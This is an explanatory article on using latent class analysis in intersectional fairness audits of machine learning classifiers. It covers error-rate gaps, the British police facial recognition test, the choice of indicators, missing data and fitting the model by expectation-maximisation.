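# Latent class analysis for intersectional audits of machine learning systems, and the reliability of the gaps it reports

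## Intersectional audits and the latent class model

Latent class analysis is a statistical method that sorts people into a small number of groups according to the attributes they tend to have together. Medical and social researchers have long used it to look for types of patient or student. An auditor can use it to find groups of people for whom a machine learning system makes more mistakes, without knowing beforehand which combinations of attributes define those groups. The differences it finds may be real, but they may also come from small groups and uncertainty about who belongs to which group, so an auditor needs to know how the method works before trusting its output.

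### What an audit measures

The audited system is a classifier, a program that uses data about a person to give one of a few answers, such as "ill" or "healthy". An audit compares those answers with the recorded truth. Suppose the system screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and calls 20 of the ill patients healthy and 90 of the healthy patients ill. Its error rate is 11% (110 mistakes in 1,000 patients). Its false negative rate, the share of ill patients it calls healthy, is 20% (20 of 100). Its false positive rate, the share of healthy patients it calls ill, is 10% (90 of 900). Medical papers often report sensitivity instead, which is 100% minus the false negative rate.

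The overall error rate in this example is close to the false positive rate because most patients are healthy. A system could miss half of the ill patients and still have a low overall error rate, so auditors usually examine false positives and false negatives separately.

Whether a false negative or a false positive does the harm depends on what the label means. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, audited CheXzero, a system that reads chest X-rays. For labels that name an illness, they compared false negative rates between groups, because a false negative tells a sick patient that they are healthy and can delay treatment. For the label "No Finding", they compared false positive rates, because there a false positive is the error that calls a sick patient healthy. Using the false negative rate for every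 label would have combined missed illnesses with healthy patients wrongly flagged as ill.

A gap is the difference in an error rate between two groups, in percentage points. If the system misses 30% of ill patients in one group and 10% in another, the gap in the false negative rate is 20 points. The auditor has to say which two groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on measuring fairness in small subgroups, compares each subgroup $S$ with everyone outside it, $\bar S$. One of its measures is the equal opportunity gap:

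$$\text{gap}(S) = \text{sensitivity in } S - \text{sensitivity in } \bar S$$

Sensitivity is one minus the false negative rate, so the formula gives the gap in the false negative rate with the sign reversed. If $S$ is the group with the 30% false negative rate and everyone else has the 10% rate, the result is minus 20 points.

Gaps also depend on the threshold the operator chooses. Most classifiers compute a score and give a positive answer when it reaches this threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers on patients from two hospitals, with the same threshold for every group. They found no significant race difference in either hospital in how well any classifier ranked images with a finding above images without it. But false positive rates differed significantly by race for 107 of the classifiers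 in one hospital, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and for 54 in the other, with a median of 6. A classifier can rank images equally well for two groups and still have different false positive rates at a shared threshold, because one group's scores are higher overall. An audit that reports a gap without the threshold is therefore incomplete.

### What single attributes miss

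The simplest audit compares groups on one attribute at a time, such as women with men, then one ethnic group with another. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) criticised this "single-axis framework" in American antidiscrimination law, which treated race and gender as mutually exclusive categories. She argued that it erases Black women because it views race and sex discrimination in terms of each group's more privileged members.

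Fairness researchers have applied the idea to machine learning. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) points out that a classifier can look fair on each attribute separately but be unfair to groups defined by a combination of attributes. For example, suppose a system is tested on equal numbers of insured women, uninsured women, insured men and uninsured men. It errs on 15% of the uninsured women and the insured men, and on 5% of the other two groups. The error rate is then 10% for women, men, insured people and uninsured people. Checking sex and insurance status separately would show no gap, even though uninsured women face three times the error rate of uninsured men.

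A recent audit of facial recognition in British policing is unusually close to a textbook example. Police use the system to compare a picture of an unknown person with stored custody photographs. They run about 25,000 such searches a month against some 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the system. For that test, reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory recruited 401 people and ran 3,914 searches for faces that had no match in the reference database. Any candidate above the threshold in such a search is a false positive.

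At a threshold of 0.8, searches with men's faces returned a false positive 1.5% of the time and searches with women's faces 3.8%, a gap of 2.3 points. For Black people the rate was 5.5%, against 0.04% for white people. An auditor who stopped there would probably report a moderate problem for women and a larger one for Black people. The intersections look quite different:

| Group | False positive rate, women | False positive rate, men |
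|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The 5.5% false positive rate for Black people averages over a 9.5-point gap between Black women and Black men, four times the gap between women and men overall. Black women made up less than a third of the women in the test, but weighting the rates by headcount suggests that they accounted for roughly three quarters of the women's false positives. Among Asian people, the gap between women and men was reversed, though it was too small for the laboratory to distinguish from chance.

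The group the system serves worst also changes with the kind of error, even for one system and one set of test images. At the stricter threshold of 0.9, nobody had a false positive, but the system failed more often to return the right person when that person was in the database. Black men fared worst on this measure, with the right match returned in 83.0% of searches, compared with 90.1% for Black women, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

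The laboratory grouped its searches by the demographics of the person in the submitted picture, but a false match harms a different person, whose custody photograph the search wrongly returns. Most of the people returned belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so the rates are still informative about who is at risk.

The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement algorithm, which police could use at settings with no significant demographic variation. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, reports a November 2026 finding by the police inspectorate that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That wording again refers only to ethnicity, so it would group Black women, at 9.9% in the laboratory's 2025 figures,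 with Black men, at 0.4%.

### Too many intersections, too few people

Checking every intersection by eye becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. An intersection is an exact combination of attribute values, or one cell of a cross-tabulation, and each added attribute multiplies the number of cells. Two yes/no attributes give four cells, six give $2^6 = 64$, and eight give 256. *Long-Term Effects of Self-Control on Alcohol Use and Sexual Behavior*, a health study of young women, notes in explaining its choice of latent class analysis that a table of that size is too large to scan by eye. The count grows faster when attributes have more than two values. Eight attributes with three levels each give $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations, a count that *A latent class analysis approach to the identification of doctoral students* uses to make the same case.

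Demographic attributes tend to have many levels. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which gives 2,520 intersections. The paper assumes that a considerable number of people would fall into each. That might be true of many intersections in a national census, but it will not be true in an audit. Ten thousand people would average about four per intersection, and because people are never spread evenly, a few common combinations would contain many people while most of the others would contain few or none.

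Even the facial recognition test, which its designers balanced with some care, had too few people to divide much further. Its six combinations of ethnicity and gender held between 45 and 86 people each. The laboratory also compared four age bands separately. Crossing them with ethnicity and gender would have made 24 cells, with an average of fewer than 16 people in each.

The sample in each intersection shrinks further when the auditor measures a false negative rate, because that rate counts only people who have the condition. Even if 10,000 people were split evenly among 64 intersections, each would contain only about 156. If one in ten has the condition, each false negative rate is based on about 16 people, and one more missed case raises it by about six percentage points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* defines the "resolution limit" as the point where the statistical uncertainty of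 an estimate exceeds the disparity it is supposed to measure.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rules out treating every intersection as a new attribute and running the usual single-attribute check on it, because the number of groups grows exponentially and each group contains few people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) likewise describes most intersections as sparsely represented. An auditor can instead check a short list of intersections chosen in advance, which works if the list includes the right one, or merge intersections into larger groups by some principle.

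Attributes tend to come in bundles. If six yes/no attributes were independent and each true of one person in five, the expected number of people with all six in a sample of 10,000 would be $10{,}000 \times 0.2^6$, or less than one. A sample from most real populations would contain many more, since someone who rents is also more likely to be uninsured, to be young and to have moved recently. If a few such bundles account for most of the pattern in the table, an auditor can work with them instead of the thousands of cells.

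### Latent classes

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced latent class analysis in 1950, and the statistician Leo Goodman put it into its standard form in 1974. *The general probability model for categorical variables*, a course page from Statistical Innovations, which makes software for the method, traces what it calls the traditional latent class model to Goodman's definition.

In machine learning, a class is a category that a classifier predicts, such as "ill". A latent class is instead a group of people inferred from their attributes, and it is called latent because no record states who belongs to it. The auditor forms these groups without using the audited system's answers, then checks how often the system errs in each one. Here, "the model" always means the latent class model, not the system under audit.

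Analysts choose a set of observed attributes, called indicators, and model the population as a mixture of a few latent classes. The model's parameters are each class's share of the population and the probability that a person in a given class has each attribute. In *Identification and characterisation of clinically distinct subgroups of adults hospitalised with influenza*, for example, these include the proportion of patients who belong to "subgroup C" and the probability that a patient in that subgroup has asthma. The attribute probabilities for a class make up its profile, which analysts use to decide what sort of people the class contains.

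With $C$ classes and $K$ indicators, the probability of observing a particular pattern of answers $y$ is

$$P(Y = y) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P(X = c) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(Y_k = y_k \mid X = c)$$

$X$ is the unseen class and $Y_k$ is the answer on indicator $k$. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, an introduction for education researchers, derives the formula in two steps. A person with pattern $y$ must belong to one of the classes, so the probability of the pattern is the sum of its probabilities within each class, weighted by the class's share. Within a class, the probability of the pattern is the product of the probabilities of the answers.

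That second step assumes conditional independence, also called "local independence": once you know a person's class, learning one of their attributes gives you no further information about the others. Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry illustrated this in 1968 with an example of 1,000 people and two journals. Of the people who read the first journal, 52% also read the second; of those who did not, only 28% did. Among the highly educated, 60% read the second journal whether or not they read the first. Among the less educated, 20% did, again regardless of whether they read the first. Education therefore accounted for the whole association between the journals. The researchers could observe education in that example. In latent class analysis, they instead use a model to find an unobserved grouping that would make the associations among the indicators disappear in the same way.

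Real attributes seldom satisfy the assumption exactly. Two indicators that measure nearly the same thing, such as renting a home and living in a rented flat, will still be related within any sensible class. Some extended versions of the model relax the assumption, as Statistical Innovations notes in *What Are Latent Classes or Latent Segments?*, but these versions are more complicated.

The assumption reduces the number of parameters needed to describe the data. A full table of six yes/no attributes has 64 cells, and because their proportions must add up to one, 63 of them are free. A model with three latent classes describes the same table with 20 parameters: two class shares, since the third follows from them, and six probabilities for each class.

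### Two classes and three indicators

A small example will be used throughout. An auditor has three yes/no indicators for each person: whether they rent their home, whether they speak another language at home, and whether they are uninsured. The population consists of two latent classes, with 90% of people in class A and 10% in class B.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.9 | 0.1 |
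| Rents a home | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Speaks another language at home | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Is uninsured | 0.1 | 0.6 |

This example gives all these numbers and the number of classes, but in practice the auditor would have to estimate them from data. With three indicators, the model uses seven numbers, as many as the free proportions in the table of patterns, so it is no more compact than the table. The example uses only three so that readers can do the sums by hand.

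The mixture produces associations that neither class has. Over the whole population, 26% of people rent and 15% are uninsured. If the two were unrelated, 3.9% of people would be both, but the model implies 6.6%. Within each class the two are unrelated, so the share of people who are both is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, in class B and 2% in class A. Renting and lacking insurance go together in this population only because both are common in class B and uncommon in class A.

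Now take someone who rents, speaks another language at home and has insurance, the pattern "yes, yes, no". The probability that a randomly chosen person belongs to class A and has this pattern is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.0486. For class B it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.0224. The posterior probability of class B, meaning the probability that this person belongs to B given their indicators, is B's part of the total:

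$$P(B \mid \text{yes, yes, no}) = \frac{0.0224}{0.0486 + 0.0224} \approx 0.32$$

This is Bayes's theorem, and the denominator is the pattern probability from the formula above. For "yes, yes, yes" the two products are 0.0054 and 0.0336, and the posterior probability of class B rises to 0.86. Most of this increase comes from the answer about insurance, because being uninsured is six times as common in B as in A, whereas being insured is less than half as common.

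The posterior probability of a class depends on the class shares as well as the answers. Someone who rents and speaks another language at home resembles the typical member of B more than the typical member of A, even if they have insurance. If the two classes were equal in size, the posterior probability of B for "yes, yes, no" would be 0.81. It is only 0.32 because A is nine times as large as B, so more of the people who give these answers belong to A.

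An audit usually needs to assign each person to a class. The common rule is modal assignment, which places each person in the class with the highest posterior probability. *Bias-Adjusted Three-Step Multilevel Latent Class Modeling with Covariates* explains that this rule is popular because it minimises classification error, the share of people assigned to the wrong class. Some error remains under any rule. The table below shows all eight patterns for a population of 10,000.

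| Rents | Other language | Uninsured | People from A | People from B | Posterior probability of B | Modal assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 54 | 336 | 0.86 | B |
| Yes | Yes | No | 486 | 224 | 0.32 | A |
| Yes | No | Yes | 126 | 144 | 0.53 | B |
| Yes | No | No | 1,134 | 96 | 0.08 | A |
| No | Yes | Yes | 216 | 84 | 0.28 | A |
| No | Yes | No | 1,944 | 56 | 0.03 | A |
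| No | No | Yes | 504 | 36 | 0.07 | A |
| No | No | No | 4,536 | 24 | 0.01 | A |

Auditors don't see the two columns that split people by true class. They see only the total for each pattern, 390 people in the first row and 710 in the second, and use the model to estimate the split.

In the table, the 1,000 members of class B are spread across all eight intersections, and the one with the most of them, uninsured renters who speak another language at home, holds only about a third. If the audited system serves members of B badly for a reason connected with their circumstances as a whole, a cell-by-cell audit would split that harm across the cells, and in most of them people from A would dilute it. Grouping by latent class could gather much of it into one larger group with a steadier error rate. The benefit is modest with three indicators, but with six or eight, three or four classes might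 replace dozens or hundreds of cells.

The approach appeals for much the same reason in studies of health inequality, where researchers don't have to name the groups beforehand. Bauer, Mahendran and colleagues (2021) note in *Latent variable and clustering methods in intersectionality research* that researchers have identified methods of this kind as suited to intersectionality. The auditor must still choose the indicators, and if the people whom the system fails differ from everyone else only in something the auditor left out, such as a disability, no latent class will separate them.

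## Choosing the attributes that define the classes

A latent class model groups people only by the attributes the auditor puts into it. If those attributes are housing, language and insurance, any gap the audit reports will be between classes that differ in those three ways. The choice of attributes therefore determines much of what the audit can conclude.

Audits of medical AI have mostly used a few attributes. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and found that 90% defined groups by demographic attributes, mainly sex and race or ethnicity. Only 19% used any socioeconomic attribute, and 8% used insurance. The researchers also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, asking, among other things,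 who might be more likely to be harmed. They identified eleven groups this way, most of them defined by socioeconomic or clinical circumstances. The list is a good source of candidate indicators, but it reflects what people expected and is not evidence of gaps.

### Positions, circumstances and experiences

Researchers outside machine learning have tried a wider range of attributes. Bauer and colleagues found 782 explicitly intersectional quantitative studies published up to May 2020. Only 16 used latent variable or clustering methods, and eight of those used latent class analysis. The 16 papers contained 15 models with clearly described groups, of which nine had four groups, three had fewer and three had more. This agreement is a little suspicious, given that the indicators ranged from household income to religious belief. All the latent class studies used statistical measures of fit, but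 some also considered whether the classes were easy to interpret, and researchers may have chosen four groups because four are easy to name and compare.

Some studies build classes from social positions, such as sex, ethnicity, age and migration status. An audit using such classes can find that the system serves people with a certain mix of positions worse than others. Discrimination law covers many of these attributes, so this kind of finding is the easiest to connect with a legal complaint, but it may still be too coarse to support one. *A comparison of single and intersectional social identities associated with discrimination* used an English mental health survey and found five classes. Three were predominantly White British and together held 88% of the sample. The other two consisted mainly of migrants "of varied ethnicity". An audit with these classes could report a gap for migrants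 but hardly one for any particular ethnic minority. The researchers first fitted separate models for men and women, but some classes became too small, so they made gender an indicator instead.

Material circumstances, such as housing, income and insurance, support a different conclusion, which is that the system works badly for people who live in a certain way, whatever their background. In one of the studies in the review, Bécares and Priest (2015) grouped children by their household finances and by measures of their schools and neighbourhoods. They found four classes, including children from poorer homes in wealthier surroundings and the reverse, and then compared outcomes by class, ethnicity and gender together. An auditor could do the same, which would keep ethnicity visible as a recorded attribute but create many more groups. Fairley, Cabieses and colleagues (2014), in *Using latent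 class analysis to develop a model*, applied 19 socioeconomic measures to 11,326 women from eight ethnic groups, and warned that some measures may not suit every group. Owning a home, for example, might go with a high income in one community and with several generations sharing a house in another.

The third possibility is to define the classes by what people say has happened to them. Friesinger, von Heimburg and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination experiences and their associations with sociodemographic factors*, used a survey in which Norwegian adults reported whether anyone had treated them worse than others in the past year for any of nine reasons, such as age, illness or skin colour. Of the 18,407 people in the analysis, 89.1% fell into a class whose members reported almost no discrimination. The rest fell into five other classes, and people in the smallest reported discrimination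 on nearly every ground. An audit with such classes could show that a system fails people who already report unfair treatment elsewhere, but auditors would need further data to learn which social groups those people belong to. Few operators of AI systems have asked their users these questions.

### How two added indicators changed the classes

Goodwin and colleagues (2018), another study in the review, fitted two latent class models to the same 1,052 people. The first used eight socioeconomic indicators: occupational class, employment status, household income, housing tenure, education, benefits, debt and frequent moves. These indicators have 4,608 possible combinations of answers, and the model grouped people into six classes. The second model added ethnicity and migration status, which raised the number of combinations to 110,592 and the number of classes to seven. The table pairs the classes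 from the two models by their descriptions. The class sizes come from *Barrier or stressor?*, in which Gazard and colleagues (2018) used the seven classes to study discrimination and health services.

| Socioeconomic indicators only | With ethnicity and migration status | People in the new class |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, homeowners | Professional, homeowners, White British | 305 |
| Professional, renters | Professional, renters, migrant, mixed ethnicity | 181 |
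| Skilled, renters | Skilled, renters, non-migrant, mixed ethnicity | 153 |
| Students, renters | Students, mixed tenure, non-migrant, mixed ethnicity | 106 |
| Economically inactive, renters | Economically inactive, renters, White British | 107 |
| | Economically inactive, renters, migrant, mixed ethnicity | 100 |
| Economically inactive, homeowners | Economically inactive, homeowners, mixed migration status and ethnicity | 100 |

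The clearest change is that the economically inactive renters split into a White British class and a migrant class. The other classes changed in membership as well as name. The new class of professional renters contains no White British people, so any White British professionals who rented must now be in another class.

Whether the second solution is better for an audit depends on why the system fails people. If it misreads the records of recent migrants, the second solution groups many of them into two classes, while the first scatters them. If it fails people with insecure housing and no job regardless of origin, the second solution splits 207 of them into two classes half the size, which makes each error rate less certain. Neither solution would show that a system serves women worse than men, because gender was not an indicator. The researchers adjusted for gender and age only when they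 related the classes to mental disorder.

### Rare categories and the people they describe

In *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) include selecting indicators and handling missing data among the decisions an analyst makes before fitting a model. They compared 313 published analyses with the guidelines and found notable discrepancies. Some common practices are also unsuited to audits, even when done well.

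Analysts tend to drop attributes that few people have, because a model cannot learn much from a handful of cases. *Phenotypic Classification of Multisystem Inflammatory Syndrome in Children Using Latent Class Analysis* removed variables that applied to at most 10% or at least 90% of patients. *Exposure patterns among Coast Guard responders to the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* required each indicator to be common enough to avoid a table with many nearly empty cells. This is sensible for describing the main types of patient or worker, but in an audit it could remove a disability that affects 3% of people, who may be the group the auditor is looking for.

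The usual alternative is to merge rare categories. In a study of 442 transgender people included in the Bauer review, Budge and colleagues (2016) kept eight categories each for sexual orientation and income but reduced race to whether someone was a person of colour, so no latent class from those data could separate Black from Asian respondents. Mahamadou and colleagues warn that merging categories erases smaller groups, and cite research in which small changes in definition doubled the measured disparity.

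Merging ethnic groups can obscure differences in the gap between women and men, as the British facial recognition test illustrates. If the laboratory had combined its Asian and Black participants in equal numbers, the false positive rate at the 0.8 threshold would have been about 6.5% for women and 2.9% for men, a gap of 3.6 points. In fact, the rate for women was 9.5 points higher than for men among Black participants, and 2.3 points lower among Asian participants.

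Other indicators can recover some of the differences lost when groups are merged into one category. Dong, Shaff and colleagues (2025), in *Toward better data disaggregation*, studied 1,026 Asian Americans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, whom American agencies often record as one group. Using education, income, language and generation since immigration, they found four classes, although a second survey gave only two. The smallest class, at 7.8%, consisted mostly of English speakers with American-born parents, who had lower incomes and less education than people in the other classes. The sample included just 21 Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, too few for any choice of indicators to help much. The researchers kept specific ancestry out of the model and compared it across the classes afterwards. An auditor can do the same with any category too rare to be an indicator, so that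 its members can still be counted.

### Redundant and irrelevant indicators

*Beyond Local Independence* (2026) notes that real data often violate conditional independence. An auditor can easily make this worse by including two attributes that record the same fact.

Take the earlier example with two latent classes, and someone who rents, speaks another language at home and has insurance. The posterior probability of class B was 0.32. Now suppose the auditor adds a fourth indicator, whether the person pays a landlord, which always has the same answer as renting. If the model treats it as independent evidence, it multiplies class A's part by another 0.2 and class B's by another 0.8:

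$$P(B \mid \text{yes, yes, no, yes}) = \frac{0.0224 \times 0.8}{0.0486 \times 0.2 + 0.0224 \times 0.8} \approx 0.65$$

Modal assignment now places this person in B instead of A, although the auditor has learned nothing new about them. The same happens to all 710 people with these answers, 486 of whom really belong to A. The number of people assigned to B rises from 660 to 1,370, so any error rate the auditor then reports for B largely describes the people who were added.

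When the auditor re-estimates the model, the duplicate can also produce extra classes. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) gives an example in which two dependent questions double the number of classes needed. In principle, enough classes can account for any dependence, but this could take as many as one class for every pattern of answers, which would recreate the full table of intersections. According to *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* (2026), practitioners often add classes to fix the poor fit caused by dependence when they should model the dependence itself.

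The Norwegian survey may have a mild form of this problem. It had separate questions on ethnic background and skin colour, and on illness and disability, and the analysis produced a class for each pair. Friesinger and colleagues suspected that each of these classes reflected a single underlying process. They regarded only two of the six classes as clustered patterns of discrimination: gender with age, and discrimination on nearly every ground. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by combining overlapping questions before the analysis. The study of inflammatory syndrome did so, and also removed variables whose correlation with another reached 0.5. A fixed cut-off like that is risky in an audit, because ethnicity and income may be strongly correlated without being the same thing.

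Irrelevant indicators do less damage. If an attribute, such as having a birthday in the first half of the year, is equally common in every class, it multiplies each class's likelihood by the same number and leaves the posterior probabilities unchanged. In a sample, however, its estimated frequencies will differ slightly between classes by chance, which adds some noise to the assignments.

Huang, Botter and Sturm (2025), in *A comparison of three approaches for clustering polytomous data*, used simulations to test how irrelevant variables affect clustering. They generated data with two to four known groups and 10, 20 or 30 informative three-category indicators, then added 0, 5 or 10 "masking variables" unrelated to the groups. They also varied other factors, giving 729 conditions with 50 datasets in each. The masking variables had a statistically significant but small effect on how well the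 methods recovered the groups. The number of groups and the amount of error in the informative indicators mattered much more. Latent class analysis did better than two common clustering methods, and it did best when the researchers chose the number of classes using the one of two criteria that penalises complexity more heavily.

These results are reassuring, but the test was fairly easy. There were always at least as many informative indicators as irrelevant ones, and every group made up at least 10% of the population. An auditor looking for a group that makes up 3% of the population, with only two useful indicators out of six, should expect worse results. Strong indicators help in such cases. *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* notes that having more indicators with probabilities near zero or one within a class can stabilise the estimates.

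An indicator may also separate classes well without helping to find errors. Students form a distinct class in the Goodwin study because they share a way of life, but that is no reason to think a given AI system treats them differently.

### Missing answers and joint records

People with a missing answer can stay in the analysis, because the model can leave that indicator out of the product and use the rest. In the two-class example, the posterior probability of class B for someone who rents and speaks another language at home is 0.86 if they are uninsured and 0.32 if they are insured. If they skipped the insurance question, the probability is 0.51.

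That figure is right only if insured and uninsured people skip the question equally often. If uninsured people were twice as likely to leave it blank, the correct probability would be 0.60. Missing answers often carry this kind of information. The researchers on the childhood syndrome suspected that missing heart scans did, since doctors decide which children to scan. They removed variables with at least 20% of values missing, excluded 389 patients who lacked ten or more variables, and filled in the remaining blanks by multiple imputation, which replaces each blank with several plausible values. An auditor who copies the exclusion rule should first check whom it removes, because the audited system may also work badly for people with patchy records.

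Recoding responses can also accidentally turn a blank into an answer. *Profiling COVID-related experiences in the United States with the Epidemic-Pandemic Impacts Inventory* coded "not applicable" as "no", so a question about losing work has the same value for someone who kept their job and someone who never had one.

The auditor needs all the indicators for the same people, together with the audited system's answers and the recorded truth. Separate totals for each indicator are not enough. In the two-class example, the totals for renting and for lacking insurance would be the same whether 3.9% or 6.6% of people both rented and lacked insurance, and the latent classes depend entirely on such differences. Neighbourhood averages are not an adequate substitute either, because they describe where someone lives and would give a rich and a poor resident of the same street identical values.

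### Keeping the errors out of the indicators

An auditor who wants to test whether the system errs more often in one class than in another should form the classes without using its errors. Otherwise the auditor would be using the same errors to form the classes and to confirm that they differ.

Suppose the system errs on 10% of people whatever their attributes, but the model fitted to a small sample by chance estimates the rate at 20% in class B and 9% in class A. If the error is one of the indicators, it affects the posterior probability of class membership. For insured renters who speak another language at home, the probability of B is 0.51 if the system erred and 0.29 if it did not, so modal assignment puts those with errors in B and those without in A. Over all eight patterns, the error rate would be about 19% among people assigned to B and about 9% among those assigned to A, and the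 audit would report a gap of about ten points even though the true error rate is the same for everyone.

Errors can also enter the indicators indirectly. When a system misses an illness, the patient may return as an emergency, so an indicator for emergency visits would partly record the system's mistakes. Choosing indicators by their correlation with errors has a similar effect. The COVID study selected 38 of 76 candidate items because they correlated significantly with a stress score. Even if none of the 76 had been related to stress, about four would have passed that test by chance. This method may suit a study that aims to describe stressful experiences, but an auditor who used it to pick indicators would bias the classes towards showing a gap. The childhood syndrome study was stricter and excluded intensive care admission, length of stay and death from its indicators.

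Classes formed without using the system's errors may split up the group that the system fails. Some methods use the errors to search for such groups, but they need separate data to test the groups they find.

### Whether a latent class is an intersection

Crenshaw's argument was about a particular group, Black women, and a form of discrimination that adding race to sex would not explain. Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, put the idea into a formula. For two yes/no attributes, let $p_{11}$ be the rate of some outcome among people with both, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ the rates among people with only one, and $p_{00}$ the rate among people with neither. The intersectional effect is

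$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$$

This is zero when the effects of the two attributes add up. For the false positive rates of Black and white people in the facial recognition test, it is 9.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.0, or 9.4 points, so the combination of race and gender accounts for nearly all of the Black women's rate.

A gap between latent classes can come from attributes that each add to the error rate separately, or from an interaction between them. Suppose that in the two-class example renting adds 10 points to the error rate and being uninsured adds another 10, with no interaction. Class B has more renters and more uninsured people, so its error rate would be 11 points above class A's. If the system instead erred 30 points more often on uninsured renters who speak another language at home, and treated everyone else alike, the gap would be 9.9 points. Even an auditor who knew everyone's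 true class could not use the gap alone to tell these situations apart. Kanubala and Valera found a similar limitation in several existing measures of intersectional fairness, which responded more strongly to additive bias in tests on artificial loan data.

A class can also mix several ethnic groups, which makes a gap affecting only one of them look smaller. The low-income migrant class from the Goodwin study was 30% Black African, 24% White from a background other than British and 21% Black Caribbean, according to *Barrier or stressor?*. The survey's 135 Black African respondents were spread over six of the seven classes and made up at most about a third of any one. If a system's error rate were 20 percentage points higher for Black Africans and unchanged for everyone else, the error rate of the most affected class would rise by only about 7 points.

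Bauer and colleagues add that conditional independence is a demanding assumption for social positions, because the classes would have to account fully for entrenched inequalities, such as the relation between race and income. They also point out that the classes may not correspond to any group that a health service could identify and help. A court may face the same problem, since no statute protects, for example, "economically inactive renters of mixed ethnicity". Exact intersections can also lack legal protection, as Kanubala and Valera note that a number of laws fail to recognise intersectional discrimination.

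*Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* describes the broader complaint that quantitative research treats everyone in a group as having the same experience. This is a weaker argument against latent classes in particular, because it applies equally to a group defined directly by race and gender, such as Black women.

Defenders of the method reply that it can reveal joint disadvantages nobody had thought to name. A good example in the review is Garnett and colleagues (2014), who asked 965 high school students about discrimination and bullying. One of their four classes combined racial and weight discrimination with a high level of bullying. Few auditors would have put race and weight together on a list of intersections to check. Bauer and colleagues agree that the method can identify distinct kinds of experience in this way,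 but they would prefer researchers to say specifically what combined rather than claim to have found intersectionality.

The reply makes a convincing case for using latent classes to search, but the objection is right about what a class gap proves. An auditor who finds a gap has good reason to compare the members of the class by recorded sex and ethnicity, and to calculate the interaction where there are enough people. A claim of intersectional discrimination should rest on these comparisons. Until they are done, the safest description of a class is its full profile, because a short name can mislead even when the class is fairly uniform. In the class that Gazard and colleagues called "White British, high SES", 14% of the people were not White British.

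## Fitting the model and choosing the number of classes

In a real audit, software estimates the class shares and profiles from the number of people with each pattern of answers. It can do this for any number of classes, so the auditor has to choose how many to use. That choice can determine whether a badly served group appears in the audit.

### Estimating the classes

Most software looks for the class shares and profiles that make the observed answers as probable as possible. It measures this by the log-likelihood, which adds up the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each person's pattern of answers:

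$$\log L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(Y = y_i)$$

The result is a negative number, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

Auditors don't know who belongs to each class, or the classes' profiles and shares. If they knew the memberships, they could get each class's profile by counting. Knowing the profiles and shares would let them use Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each class. The software therefore starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations, a procedure called the expectation-maximisation algorithm. *Advancing clustering methods in physics education research* (Wang, Sundstrom and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a repeated pair of steps. The expectation step uses the current shares and profiles to compute everyone's posterior probabilities of class membership, and the maximisation step uses those probabilities to update the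 shares and profiles.

In the two-class example with 10,000 people, the software might start with classes of equal size and each attribute true of 20% of class A and 50% of class B. With these starting values, the posterior probability of B is 0.94 for someone who answers yes to all three questions and 0.20 for someone who answers no to all three. The expectation step uses these probabilities to divide the people with each answer pattern between the classes. It assigns B 367 of the 390 people with three yeses and 895 of the 4,560 people with three noes. Over all eight patterns, B receives 4,143 people.

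The maximisation step then uses these fractional people as counts to update the model. Class B's share becomes 41%. About 1,755 of its 4,143 members rent, so its probability of renting becomes 42%. The same calculation gives 52% for speaking another language at home and 26% for being uninsured. In class A, the three probabilities fall to 14%, 21% and 7%. The software uses these values in the next expectation step and repeats both steps until the log-likelihood almost stops changing.

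This first round raises the log-likelihood from about −17,326 to −16,185. The true values give −16,124, the best any model could do with this table. One round therefore achieves 95% of the possible improvement, but it still estimates B at 41% of the population instead of the correct 10%. If the software stops too early, the fit can look nearly perfect while the class sizes are badly wrong.

### Starting again from different guesses

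A round of the algorithm never lowers the log-likelihood, but the algorithm can still stop at estimates that don't maximise it. If the software starts with identical profiles for A and B, the expectation step divides every pattern in the same proportions, and the maximisation step gives both classes the average profile of the whole population. Further rounds change nothing, so the log-likelihood stays at −16,368 and the auditor sees two classes with identical profiles.

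Random starting values avoid that problem, but they can lead to a local maximum, a solution that no small change would improve even though a very different one fits better. The standard precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starts, keep the solution with the highest log-likelihood, and check that several starts reached it. If only one did, more starts might find a better solution.

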